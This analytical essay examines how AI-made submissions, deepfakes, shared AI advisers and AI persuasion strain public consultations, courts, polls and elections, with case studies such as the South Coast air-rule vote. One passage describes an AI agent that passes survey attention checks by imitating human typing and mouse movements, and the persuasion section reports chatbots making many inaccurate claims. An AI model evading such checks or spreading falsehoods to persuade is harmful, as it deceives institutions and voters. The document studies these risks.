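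No group can fix this alone by sending fewer submissions. If one group went back to 45 while the others didn't, its share of the influence would fall to about 0.01 per cent, worth roughly a dollar. If all ten agreed to send 45 each, each would pay 90 cents instead of $900 for the same influence. But a group that broke the agreement by sending about 13,800 would get 97 per cent of the influence for $277.

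The outcome is very different if only some groups have the tool. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for contestants with unequal stakes, and the same formula applies to unequal costs.

| Groups with the two-cent tool | Submissions received | Share that staff can read | Who has the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | All | Ten groups, 10% each |
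| One | 500 | All | One group, 99.9% |
| Two | 250,000 | 0.4% | Two groups, 50% each |
| All ten | 450,000 | 0.2% | Ten groups, 10% each |

A group that has the tool to itself sends about 500 submissions, for about $10. The other nine groups send almost none, because a $20 submission would win them slightly less than $20 of influence. Almost all the influence has gone to one group, but the office has no reason to suspect a problem because it receives hardly more mail than before. In this model, wider access causes the flood by ending that group's dominance, since a second group with the tool would compete with the first. Dominance over a single planning decision falls well short of power concentration, but a group that kept the tool to itself across many decisions would come closer.

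The model assumes that the office rewards volume, that all the groups care equally, that the ten-thousandth submission is as easy to produce as the first, and that staff can't simply discard near-copies. Another weakness is that staff could sample the submissions. If they read a random 1,000 of the 450,000, they would find about 100 from each group and could still tell how the groups compare, but they would miss the content of the rest. That would matter little if each submission were just a vote for one side, but staff could miss an important one, such as a report of a flood drain missing from the office's maps. Sampling may not be an option either, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that many agencies have a binding duty to accept and process what people send them. Real agencies have been flooded with comments, in some cases before generative AI existed.

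### How fakes weaken genuine evidence

Fakes can do harm even if everyone has time to look at everything and nobody believes a fake. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 politicians have taken bribes, and that witnesses have filmed half of the guilty ones doing it, so 100 genuine videos are in circulation. Only 0.5 per cent of the 800 innocent politicians, or four people, appear in a fake. A voter who sees an incriminating video can be about 96 per cent sure that the politician is guilty, because 100 of the 104 videos are real.

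Then fakes become easy to make, and 25 per cent of the innocent politicians (200 people) appear in one. The 100 genuine videos are now among 300, so a voter who reasons just as carefully can be only about 33 per cent sure that any one of them is genuine.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of guilt before any video appears, g the chance of a video if the politician is guilty, and f the chance of one if the politician is innocent, then the probability of guilt after a video appears is

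pg / (pg + (1 − p)f)

With p at 20 per cent and g at 50 per cent, a video used to raise the voter's belief by 76 percentage points and now raises it by 13. Suppose voters remove any politician they think is more likely guilty than not. They used to remove the 100 guilty politicians on film and four innocent ones, but now they remove nobody. This is a loss of accountability, one of the abilities used to define democratic erosion, and it can happen even if the people making the fakes share no purpose and don't know about each other. The guilty also gain a *liar's dividend*, because a politician who calls a genuine video fake is now making a reasonable claim. Experiments can test how far real audiences accept such claims.

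The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes (realistic videos made with machine learning) threaten knowledge because they reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. *Real Fakes* adds that fakes can undermine knowledge even when people's true beliefs don't change. A voter who still believes a genuine video has a true belief, but may no longer have good enough grounds for it to count as knowledge. Ferrara (2026) goes further in *The Generative AI Paradox*, suggesting that societies may rationally come to discount digital evidence altogether, which would make it harder for courts, journalists and election officials to establish what happened.

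How much of this to expect depends mostly on f, the share of innocent politicians who appear in a fake. Atencia-Linares (2022) uses biologists' models of animal signalling to argue, in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, that deepfakes may well produce more false positives and still be a negligible threat. The arithmetic partly supports that view. If f were 2 per cent, a voter who saw a video would still be 86 per cent sure that the politician was guilty, and belief drops below half only when f exceeds one in eight. But f may vary between politicians, since a national leader may well appear in many fakes and a district councillor in none.

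The example also assumes that the voter can't tell a fake by looking and knows nothing else about the case. A newspaper that traced where videos came from, caught nine fakes in ten and passed every genuine one would bring the voter's belief back up to 83 per cent. The voter would then be relying on the newspaper rather than on the video, so the damage would be worst where people trust no such newspaper. If fakers also targeted guilty politicians, as they presumably would, a video would be slightly better evidence of guilt, but the voter's belief would rise only from 33 to 38 per cent.

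### When a thousand voices count as ninety-one

Democracies also rely on large numbers of people to cancel out one another's mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet stated the idea as a theorem in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Then the more people vote, the more likely the majority is to be right, with the probability approaching certainty. If 1,000 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

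Some political questions have no correct answer, and the theorem does not apply to those. For the rest, the assumption of independence is still a problem, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons. They may have read the same misleading report, or learned to think about the problem in the same terms. One voter's error is then a sign that others have probably erred too.

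Even slight dependence of this kind is costly. Let r be the average correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent voices that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this formula for panels of AI models that act as judges, but it applies equally to people. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. With r at 0.01, 1,000 people provide about as much information as 91 independent people. The correlation between any two people's errors is tiny, but 1,000 people form almost half a million pairs, and the shared part of their errors does not cancel out as the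 group grows. Adding more people barely helps because the formula can never exceed 1/r, so even a million people with the same correlation are worth just under 100 independent ones.

Under the normal approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), these figures mean that the majority's accuracy falls from about 99.9 per cent to about 83 per cent when each voter is right 55 per cent of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models correlated errors differently and also finds that some risk of error remains however large the group becomes.

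A shared AI adviser could easily produce a correlation of 0.01. That would happen if each voter had a one-in-ten chance of copying the same assistant, which is right 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise decided alone. The 83 per cent figure is then too optimistic, because the copied errors all come at once. A direct calculation for 1,000 voters gives about 72 per cent. A larger electorate does even worse. Among a million voters, the correct majority among those deciding alone is too small to outvote the copiers when the assistant is wrong, so the electorate is right only as often as the assistant, 55 per cent of the time.

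Of the three mechanisms, this one comes closest to concentrated power, since a supplier that noticed its influence could tilt close decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that, without anyone intending it, agreement could come to reflect what models have in common rather than shared evidence, and that this would be hard to notice. Nobody else sees what an assistant tells its user, so others can't challenge it in public the way a rival newspaper can attack a false story.

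The fall from 99.9 per cent overstates the harm from AI, because voters were never independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The harm from AI therefore comes only from the correlation it adds to what newspapers, parties and schools already create. For instance, if r rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the majority's accuracy would fall from 83 to 76 per cent under the approximation.

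AI advice can also make each voter better informed. If it raised individual accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent and left r at 0.01, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. The effect of a widely used assistant on collective judgement therefore depends on both how much it improves people's accuracy and how similar it makes their errors. An assistant that is usually right could easily do more good than harm.

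### What effort used to reveal

When messages become easier to send, an office can also learn less from them about how much the senders care. Suppose a new bus route would benefit 1,000 residents by $5 each and cost another 50 residents $1,000 each. If a letter takes $20 of a person's time, and people write only when they have more than that at stake, the office gets 50 letters, all against the route, and learns that at least 50 people care a good deal. If a letter costs two cents, all 1,050 residents write, and 95 per cent of the letters support a route that does ten times as much harm as good. Every letter is sincere, but the office can no longer infer that each writer has more than $20 at stake.

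The economist Michael Spence described signals of this kind in 1973. In his model, able workers can produce a signal, such as a qualification, more easily than others, so some people find it worth the effort and others don't. An employer can therefore learn about applicants' ability from the signal even if they learned nothing useful in earning it. In the bus example, residents differ in how much they have at stake rather than in how much effort a letter takes. In both cases, the signal is informative because some people decide it isn't worth sending.

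*A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006) applies the same logic to American administrative law. Judges often review regulations whose science they cannot assess, and they tend to focus on how well the agency has explained itself. Stephenson argues that this is useful even if, as critics object, such judges can't evaluate the explanation either. A long, detailed and polished explanation takes time and money to produce, so an agency that produces one must think the policy valuable. The court can learn something from that as long as it and the agency tend to want similar things. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite this article for the idea that effort limits what the public sends to agencies, which extends Stephenson's argument, because his signals go from an agency to a court. AI could also weaken his original argument, since an agency could now produce a long and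 polished justification for a rule it hardly cares about.

The best measurements of such a signal losing its value come from the job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks and applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and compared the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period from then until July 2024.

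Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation stronger improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Between late March and July 2024, the same improvement was worth a cut of $14.85, about 42 per cent less. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers seem to have considered more applications, about 17 instead of 12, but a smaller share of the total.

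Employers had good reason to become less impressed by strong proposals. Stronger proposals used to come from people who had spent longer on them, and those people were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the strength of a hired worker's proposal no longer predicted such a rating. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text. Even before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing their proposal.

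These are comparisons over time, so other changes in the market may explain some of the difference, especially the rise in applications. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Yet employers as a group lose nothing, because a 5 per cent fall in wages makes up for the weaker hires. A public agency that can no longer tell which objections are serious gets no offsetting gain.

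*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improve cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but make them less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT. Evaluators' errors were 4 to 9 per cent larger when the writers had access to ChatGPT, because it helped novices slightly more than experts and made the two groups' pitches harder to tell apart.

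The exception was writers from non-English-speaking countries. In that group, AI helped the experts more, and evaluators judged the writers more accurately. The same could well happen with letters to officials. A fisherman who knows the river but writes poorly may get a fair hearing, and an agency that used to mistake good prose for knowledge would then learn more from the letters it receives.

### When receivers adapt

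These receivers don't have to keep behaving as the models assume. If an office stops rewarding volume, the ten groups have no reason to send 45,000 submissions each, so the flood should stop. This is a good reply to the contest model, which assumes that volume brings influence.

But the office loses a measure of how much people care. If it counts each resident once, however many letters they send, it still finds 95 per cent support for the bus route. The old letters were a crude measure that favoured organised groups and people with free time, but the office could use them to tell a $1,000 loss from a $5 gain.

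The office could make submitting costly again by charging a fee. In the contest model, a fee of $19.98 per submission would return every group to exactly 45. But $20 matters much less to a property developer than to a tenant, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect fees and complicated forms to favour the people who can most easily deal with them. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators who saw AI-assisted pitches wanted more evidence of other kinds, such as background checks, which cost more than reading. Freelancer.com could show employers how long each applicant spent on a proposal, but software can inflate that time by waiting two minutes before it submits.

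Agencies could also use AI to read all 450,000 submissions, and if it summarised them faithfully, staff would find out about the missing drain. That would repair much of the damage in the contest model, although the AI's errors would then affect whose objections reach a human. The summaries would not show how much each writer cares, because the submissions no longer contain that information. Correcting for correlated opinions has a similar limit. An official who knows that 1,000 correlated opinions are only as informative as 91 independent ones can avoid being overconfident, but cannot recover what the other 909 would have added if people had thought for themselves.

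Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest randomly selected citizen panels, which nobody can flood because the office chooses the members. A random panel is good at finding out what most people think after considering a question. But a panel of 50 drawn from a city of a million would almost certainly include none of the 50 residents who would lose $1,000 from the bus route. The panel could invite them to give evidence if it could find out who they were.

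## What happens when AI-written submissions flood public institutions?

Fake comments flooded public consultations before AI could write them. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), consulted the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to it. One 19-year-old student had sent another 7.7 million opposing repeal, under names that a program made up. New York later fined firms that had worked for the broadband companies, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticised the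 fines as far too light.

Five years before ChatGPT, a single person with no client could already flood a federal agency with comments. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, regulators discovered more than a million fake comments in favour of repeal only because hundreds of thousands of them were worded so similarly. A language model can word every comment differently for almost nothing. AI may therefore make floods harder to recognise more than it makes them larger.

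The 2017 flood probably did not change the outcome. The FCC's majority had proposed the repeal before asking for comments, and it voted for repeal that December. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that American law requires federal agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in comments but does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. In the experience of Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in government, a very high total can hide the few comments that would help an agency improve a rule.

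Comment totals still shape news coverage, and until recently people could inflate them without AI or mass submissions. The form on the federal comment website asked how many people a submission represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and added it to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a consultation with 310 comments. By the next day, it appeared to have more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

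Elected officials have more reason to care how many people write to them, because those people also vote. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices treat AI-written emails differently. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators on gun control, abortion, policing, taxes, education and health care. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 17 per cent of the students' emails and 15 per cent of GPT-3's, and on some issues the response rates were almost the same.

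GPT-3 is primitive by today's standards, so the small gap in reply rates between its letters and human-written ones has probably closed. But a reply shows only that an office took the letter for an ordinary one. Staff may answer with a standard paragraph, and Kreps and Kriner did not test whether any legislator changed a vote.

### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, after nearly two years of work, its staff put two rules to its board that would have moved homes from gas to electric furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to raise electric models to 30 per cent of sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Residents could still have bought gas appliances, but each would have carried a fee, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace.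 The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 in opposition, sent through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. The Los Angeles Times established this from public records in a report that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and would not tell the newspaper who paid. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. This ties him to the industry but doesn't prove that the gas company funded the campaign.

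Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their methods in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick guaranteed Klink a result and contacted more than half a million people from its database, with messages about household costs rather than pollutants. Halfway through the campaign, the agency amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick ran a second round and collected three times as many emails. Clevinger said CiviClick had used personalised letters instead of standard form letters. On 6 June the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

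The emails made agency staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several had come from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Of the five who answered, two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about the comments under their names.

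Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish how common the problem was. Even if the five people who answered were typical, the true share of denials could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Some of the three may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch. Associations of Californian cities and counties were less careful. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), they wrote that "many" of the people contacted had not known about the messages.

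No one has shown that AI wrote the emails, either. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that the agency found the emails suspect after examining their language patterns and metadata, but did not establish that AI had written them. The number of emails is not proof either, because twenty thousand emails from half a million people is a 4 per cent response, which a well-funded campaign could plausibly get from real residents.

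The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said that CiviClick made the ultimate difference. But Klink had run the campaign himself, and the board faced other pressure. The federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie.

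If the campaign invented thousands of objectors and changed the result, the board would have misread the people it serves, which is a failure of a democratic institution. But this would still be an organised interest paying for cheap, fake public comments, as the broadband companies did in 2017, rather than many users wearing an institution down without a common purpose. If AI was involved, the case fits the weak form of the claim, because defeating an appliance rule is an ordinary political aim. In the contest model, it is closest to the situation in which only one group has the tool.

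When regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area considered a similar rule on water heaters, a software company that uses AI sent them at least 85 letters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). At least ten people said they had never written the letters sent in their names. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rules, though the council would not say what the money was for. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Bloomberg checked nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal proposal on retirement savings and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). That shows impersonation, but not that anyone used AI.

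Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, and none seems to have been announced since.

The South Coast case helped to produce California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). The law specifies that an AI system is not a "person" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.

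The assembly committee noted that no agency currently treats AI systems as people, so the effect of the definition is unclear. The ban on impersonation is more concrete, but it would not cover the South Coast letters if Clevinger is right that AI was not involved. It also would not prevent a flood of AI-written letters from residents who each send one under their own names, since they would be complying with the law.

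### Many people writing for themselves

American federal courts offer the best evidence on uncoordinated use of AI. People have the right to bring a civil case without a lawyer, but few used to manage it, because a complaint must show that the court has jurisdiction and state enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. An AI assistant can now help with both.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving people who represented themselves was about 11 per cent for two decades, but reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. That amounted to 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The growth came in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where a case depends largely on a clear account of the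 facts. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It found AI-written text in 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. They attribute the pattern to many individuals acting in their own interest, with no firm or organiser directing them.

The extra cases create more work for judges and clerks. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response, order or hearing. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase probably reflects more cases rather than more activity in each, since the number of cases had almost doubled. When the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, it temporarily stopped accepting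 them. Federal courts can't refuse all new cases in this way, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

Shah and Levy acknowledge that AI's share of the increase is open to dispute. Everyone gained access to the tools at about the same time, so there is no group without them to use for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt may explain much of the trend, since people who cannot pay their credit card bills cannot afford a lawyer. It adds that the self-represented share also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, from 10 to 14 per cent. The largest recent jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were withdrawing from cases they used to bring on people's behalf.

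These are strong reasons not to attribute the whole increase to AI. But *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, which persisted after adjustments for earlier trends and other factors. Another objection in the Georgetown reply is that AI detectors may not work on legal text. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before generative AI, however, so false alarms seem to have been rare here.

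Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending any faster, so the increase in cases means more work for the courts, but they did not show that other litigants now wait longer. They saw little change in the quality of the cases. The Georgetown reply is more favourable, noting from their figures that self-represented people now lose 6 per cent less often and settle 3 per cent more often. According to an online summary, *The New Pro Se* found no link between AI-assisted drafting and better outcomes. If the new cases are about as good as the old ones, many people with reasonable claims used to stay out of court because they could not afford a lawyer. Letting them in is a democratic gain, and it would erode democracy only if the backlog grew so long that courts could no longer hold anyone to account.

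Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that handles disputes with banks and lenders, have risen faster. It received 6.6 million in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88 per cent concerned credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. The companies that compile those reports blame AI bots and "credit repair" firms, which promise to remove bad debts from a customer's record, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. These companies have an interest in discrediting complaints about themselves, but a blog analysis, Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, gives some independent support for part of their account. It found that 43 per cent of all the complaint texts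 the bureau has published came from templates.

The doubling is poor evidence of AI's effects, since people can use templates without AI, but it is better evidence that a flood can happen without any political purpose. Each borrower wants to get rid of a bad debt and each firm wants a fee, but together they make it harder to find the complaints of people whose credit reports really are wrong.

There is plenty of concern about AI-written planning objections and records requests, but little measurement of their effects. In Britain, a couple who had spent hundreds of hours opposing a building conversion near their home built a service called Objector. It uses AI to search a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and drafts letters and speeches. This lets neighbours make a sound objection without a planning lawyer, but it can also make a weak objection look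 respectable. When California's legislature passed SB 1159, it cited expert warnings about Objector but gave no count of objections or delays.

Records requests raise the same conflict between access and workload. A reporter or researcher may need to ask hundreds of agencies for the same document to learn how common a practice is, and AI makes that practical. The First Amendment Coalition, a press freedom group that opposed SB 1159, fears that the law will deter such work. It also argues that agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad or burdensome. That helps with a single enormous request, but it helps less when a thousand people each send a reasonable one.

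### Polls can take in fake answers too

AI can also pose as people in the surveys that an agency might commission if it no longer trusted its mail, as the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in a 2025 article in PNAS. He built an AI agent that answered online questionnaires as an invented person with a given age, income and politics. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

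Each survey completed by Westwood's AI agent cost about five cents, while a human respondent might earn $1.50. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. Those polls were close, which made the result easier to change. The calculation shows what an AI agent could do and is not evidence that agents had already corrupted those polls.

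Survey researchers reply that the danger depends on how a poll finds its respondents. Westwood's agent is most dangerous to panels that anyone can join for pay. The Pew Research Center instead invites people by post at randomly chosen addresses, so nobody can enrol a thousand invented people. This method is slower and costs more. It is also only a partial defence, because a real respondent can still have an AI assistant fill in the questionnaire, even if nobody is attacking the poll.

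### Defences, and the people they keep out

South Coast officials are considering a secure portal and a check that a human sent each comment. Lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode, keep commenting easy but would do little against a campaign with a good database of residents. A confirmation message sent to the named person would work better against impersonation, if the agency had a genuine address and the person replied. Stricter identity checks would catch more fakes but deter people with reason to stay anonymous, such as tenants complaining about their landlord or workers about their employer. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed SB 1159, pointed out that California's open-meeting law lets people comment under an alias. Requiring everyone to appear in person would be worse for carers, shift workers and many disabled people, who gained most when meetings went online.

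A limit on how much one person can send would stop one person with an AI agent from sending thousands of letters, but not 20,000 people from sending one each. SB 1159 sets a loose limit by protecting personal use of AI only at a volume "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation", without giving a number. A journalist who sends the same request to all 58 California counties might exceed it, as might a resident who comments on every item at every council meeting, which clerks have tolerated for years.

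Agencies could also try to screen out AI-written text. Some federal agencies were considering this in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This seems the worst option. Detectors miss paraphrased text, and the Georgetown reply cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English speakers more often. Even a perfect detector would reject a letter from a disabled person who needs AI to write, while accepting a dishonest one that a lobbyist typed by hand. SB 1159 lets agencies use verification tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. But the assembly committee describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they may be little help with a letter.

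A more promising approach is AI triage, in which software groups submissions by argument and passes each distinct point to staff. This suits federal agencies, which are legally required to consider arguments rather than totals. In testimony to Congress, Noveck (2025) recommended AI tools to help legislators listen to the public, who send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. Triage is most likely to fail people whose point is unusual or badly expressed, because software may file it under a more common complaint. Staff could look for such mistakes by reading a random sample from each group.

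The CFPB's response to its flood of complaints shows how a defence can discourage the people it should protect. In February 2026 the bureau began showing warnings to anyone filing a complaint and requiring them to confirm their eligibility. The bureau says it is correcting flaws that made the system less useful. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, called the new statements onerous and legally dubious in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The warnings also apply to complaints unrelated to credit reports. Officials who would prefer fewer complaints can use a flood to justify discouraging people from filing them.

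Randomly selected panels avoid much of this, since nobody can flood them. For a citizens' assembly, organisers usually send out thousands of invitations and, from those who accept, choose a group that matches the population by age, sex and region. Members then spend several days hearing evidence and discussing it in small groups with a facilitator, which gives them time to change their minds.

Most people invited to join an assembly decline, and those who accept tend to have more free time and more interest in politics. Pay and childcare help more people take part, but confident speakers still have an advantage in discussion. The organisers also gain influence because they choose the question and the experts. Whether they could turn that influence into lasting power depends on who can replace them. An assembly can also miss the few people whom a decision affects most. An agency could keep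 accepting public comments and let the assembly weigh the objections they raise, but somebody would still have to read the comments.

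## Has AI-made political content changed opinions or votes?

AI-made political content is mostly aimed at voters, and includes campaign videos, chatbots and social media accounts with no real person behind them. To judge the harm, we need to separate how persuasive this content is when people pay attention to it, how much of it campaigns and others put out, and how many opinions or votes it changes. These can differ, because AI can persuade people in an experiment without changing the result of an election.

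### Persuasion in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, chatted with a model instructed to move them towards one side, and then rated the statements again. The effect of the chat is the difference between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

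On average, a conversation with an AI model moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved it by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant, a tactic many people worry about, increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The most effective instruction was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It produced a 10.6-point effect, compared with 8.3 points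 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less effective.

These claims were not always accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Such a model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Six or seven of them, almost 30 per cent, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

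The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making so many claims. A campaign that chose the most persuasive chatbot could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

Small actors can do this too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that had learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds. At each turn, the small model wrote at least a dozen replies and the second model chose which one to send. This raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The result is therefore relevant to the dispute over releasing model weights.

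Candidates are a harder test of AI persuasion than policies, since voters usually know more about candidates and may have supported a party for years. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments conducted around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to short conversations with an AI model that argued for one of the top two candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video ads, and about a third of the movement remained more than a month later.

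The models in this study also persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that such uneven errors can spread even when a model is instructed to be truthful.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones are probably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

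### From a survey to an electorate

None of these experiments measures what would happen to an electorate. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the effect on participants, but they had all agreed to take part, usually for money. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People who come across political content while scrolling on their phones haven't agreed to engage with it and can leave within seconds.

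The British participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they continued for seven, over nine minutes. That suggests people can find these conversations interesting once they have started. But the participants had already set aside time for a survey, so the conversations didn't have to compete with friends or entertainment for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call getting people's attention the critical bottleneck, because the long, dense conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to have.

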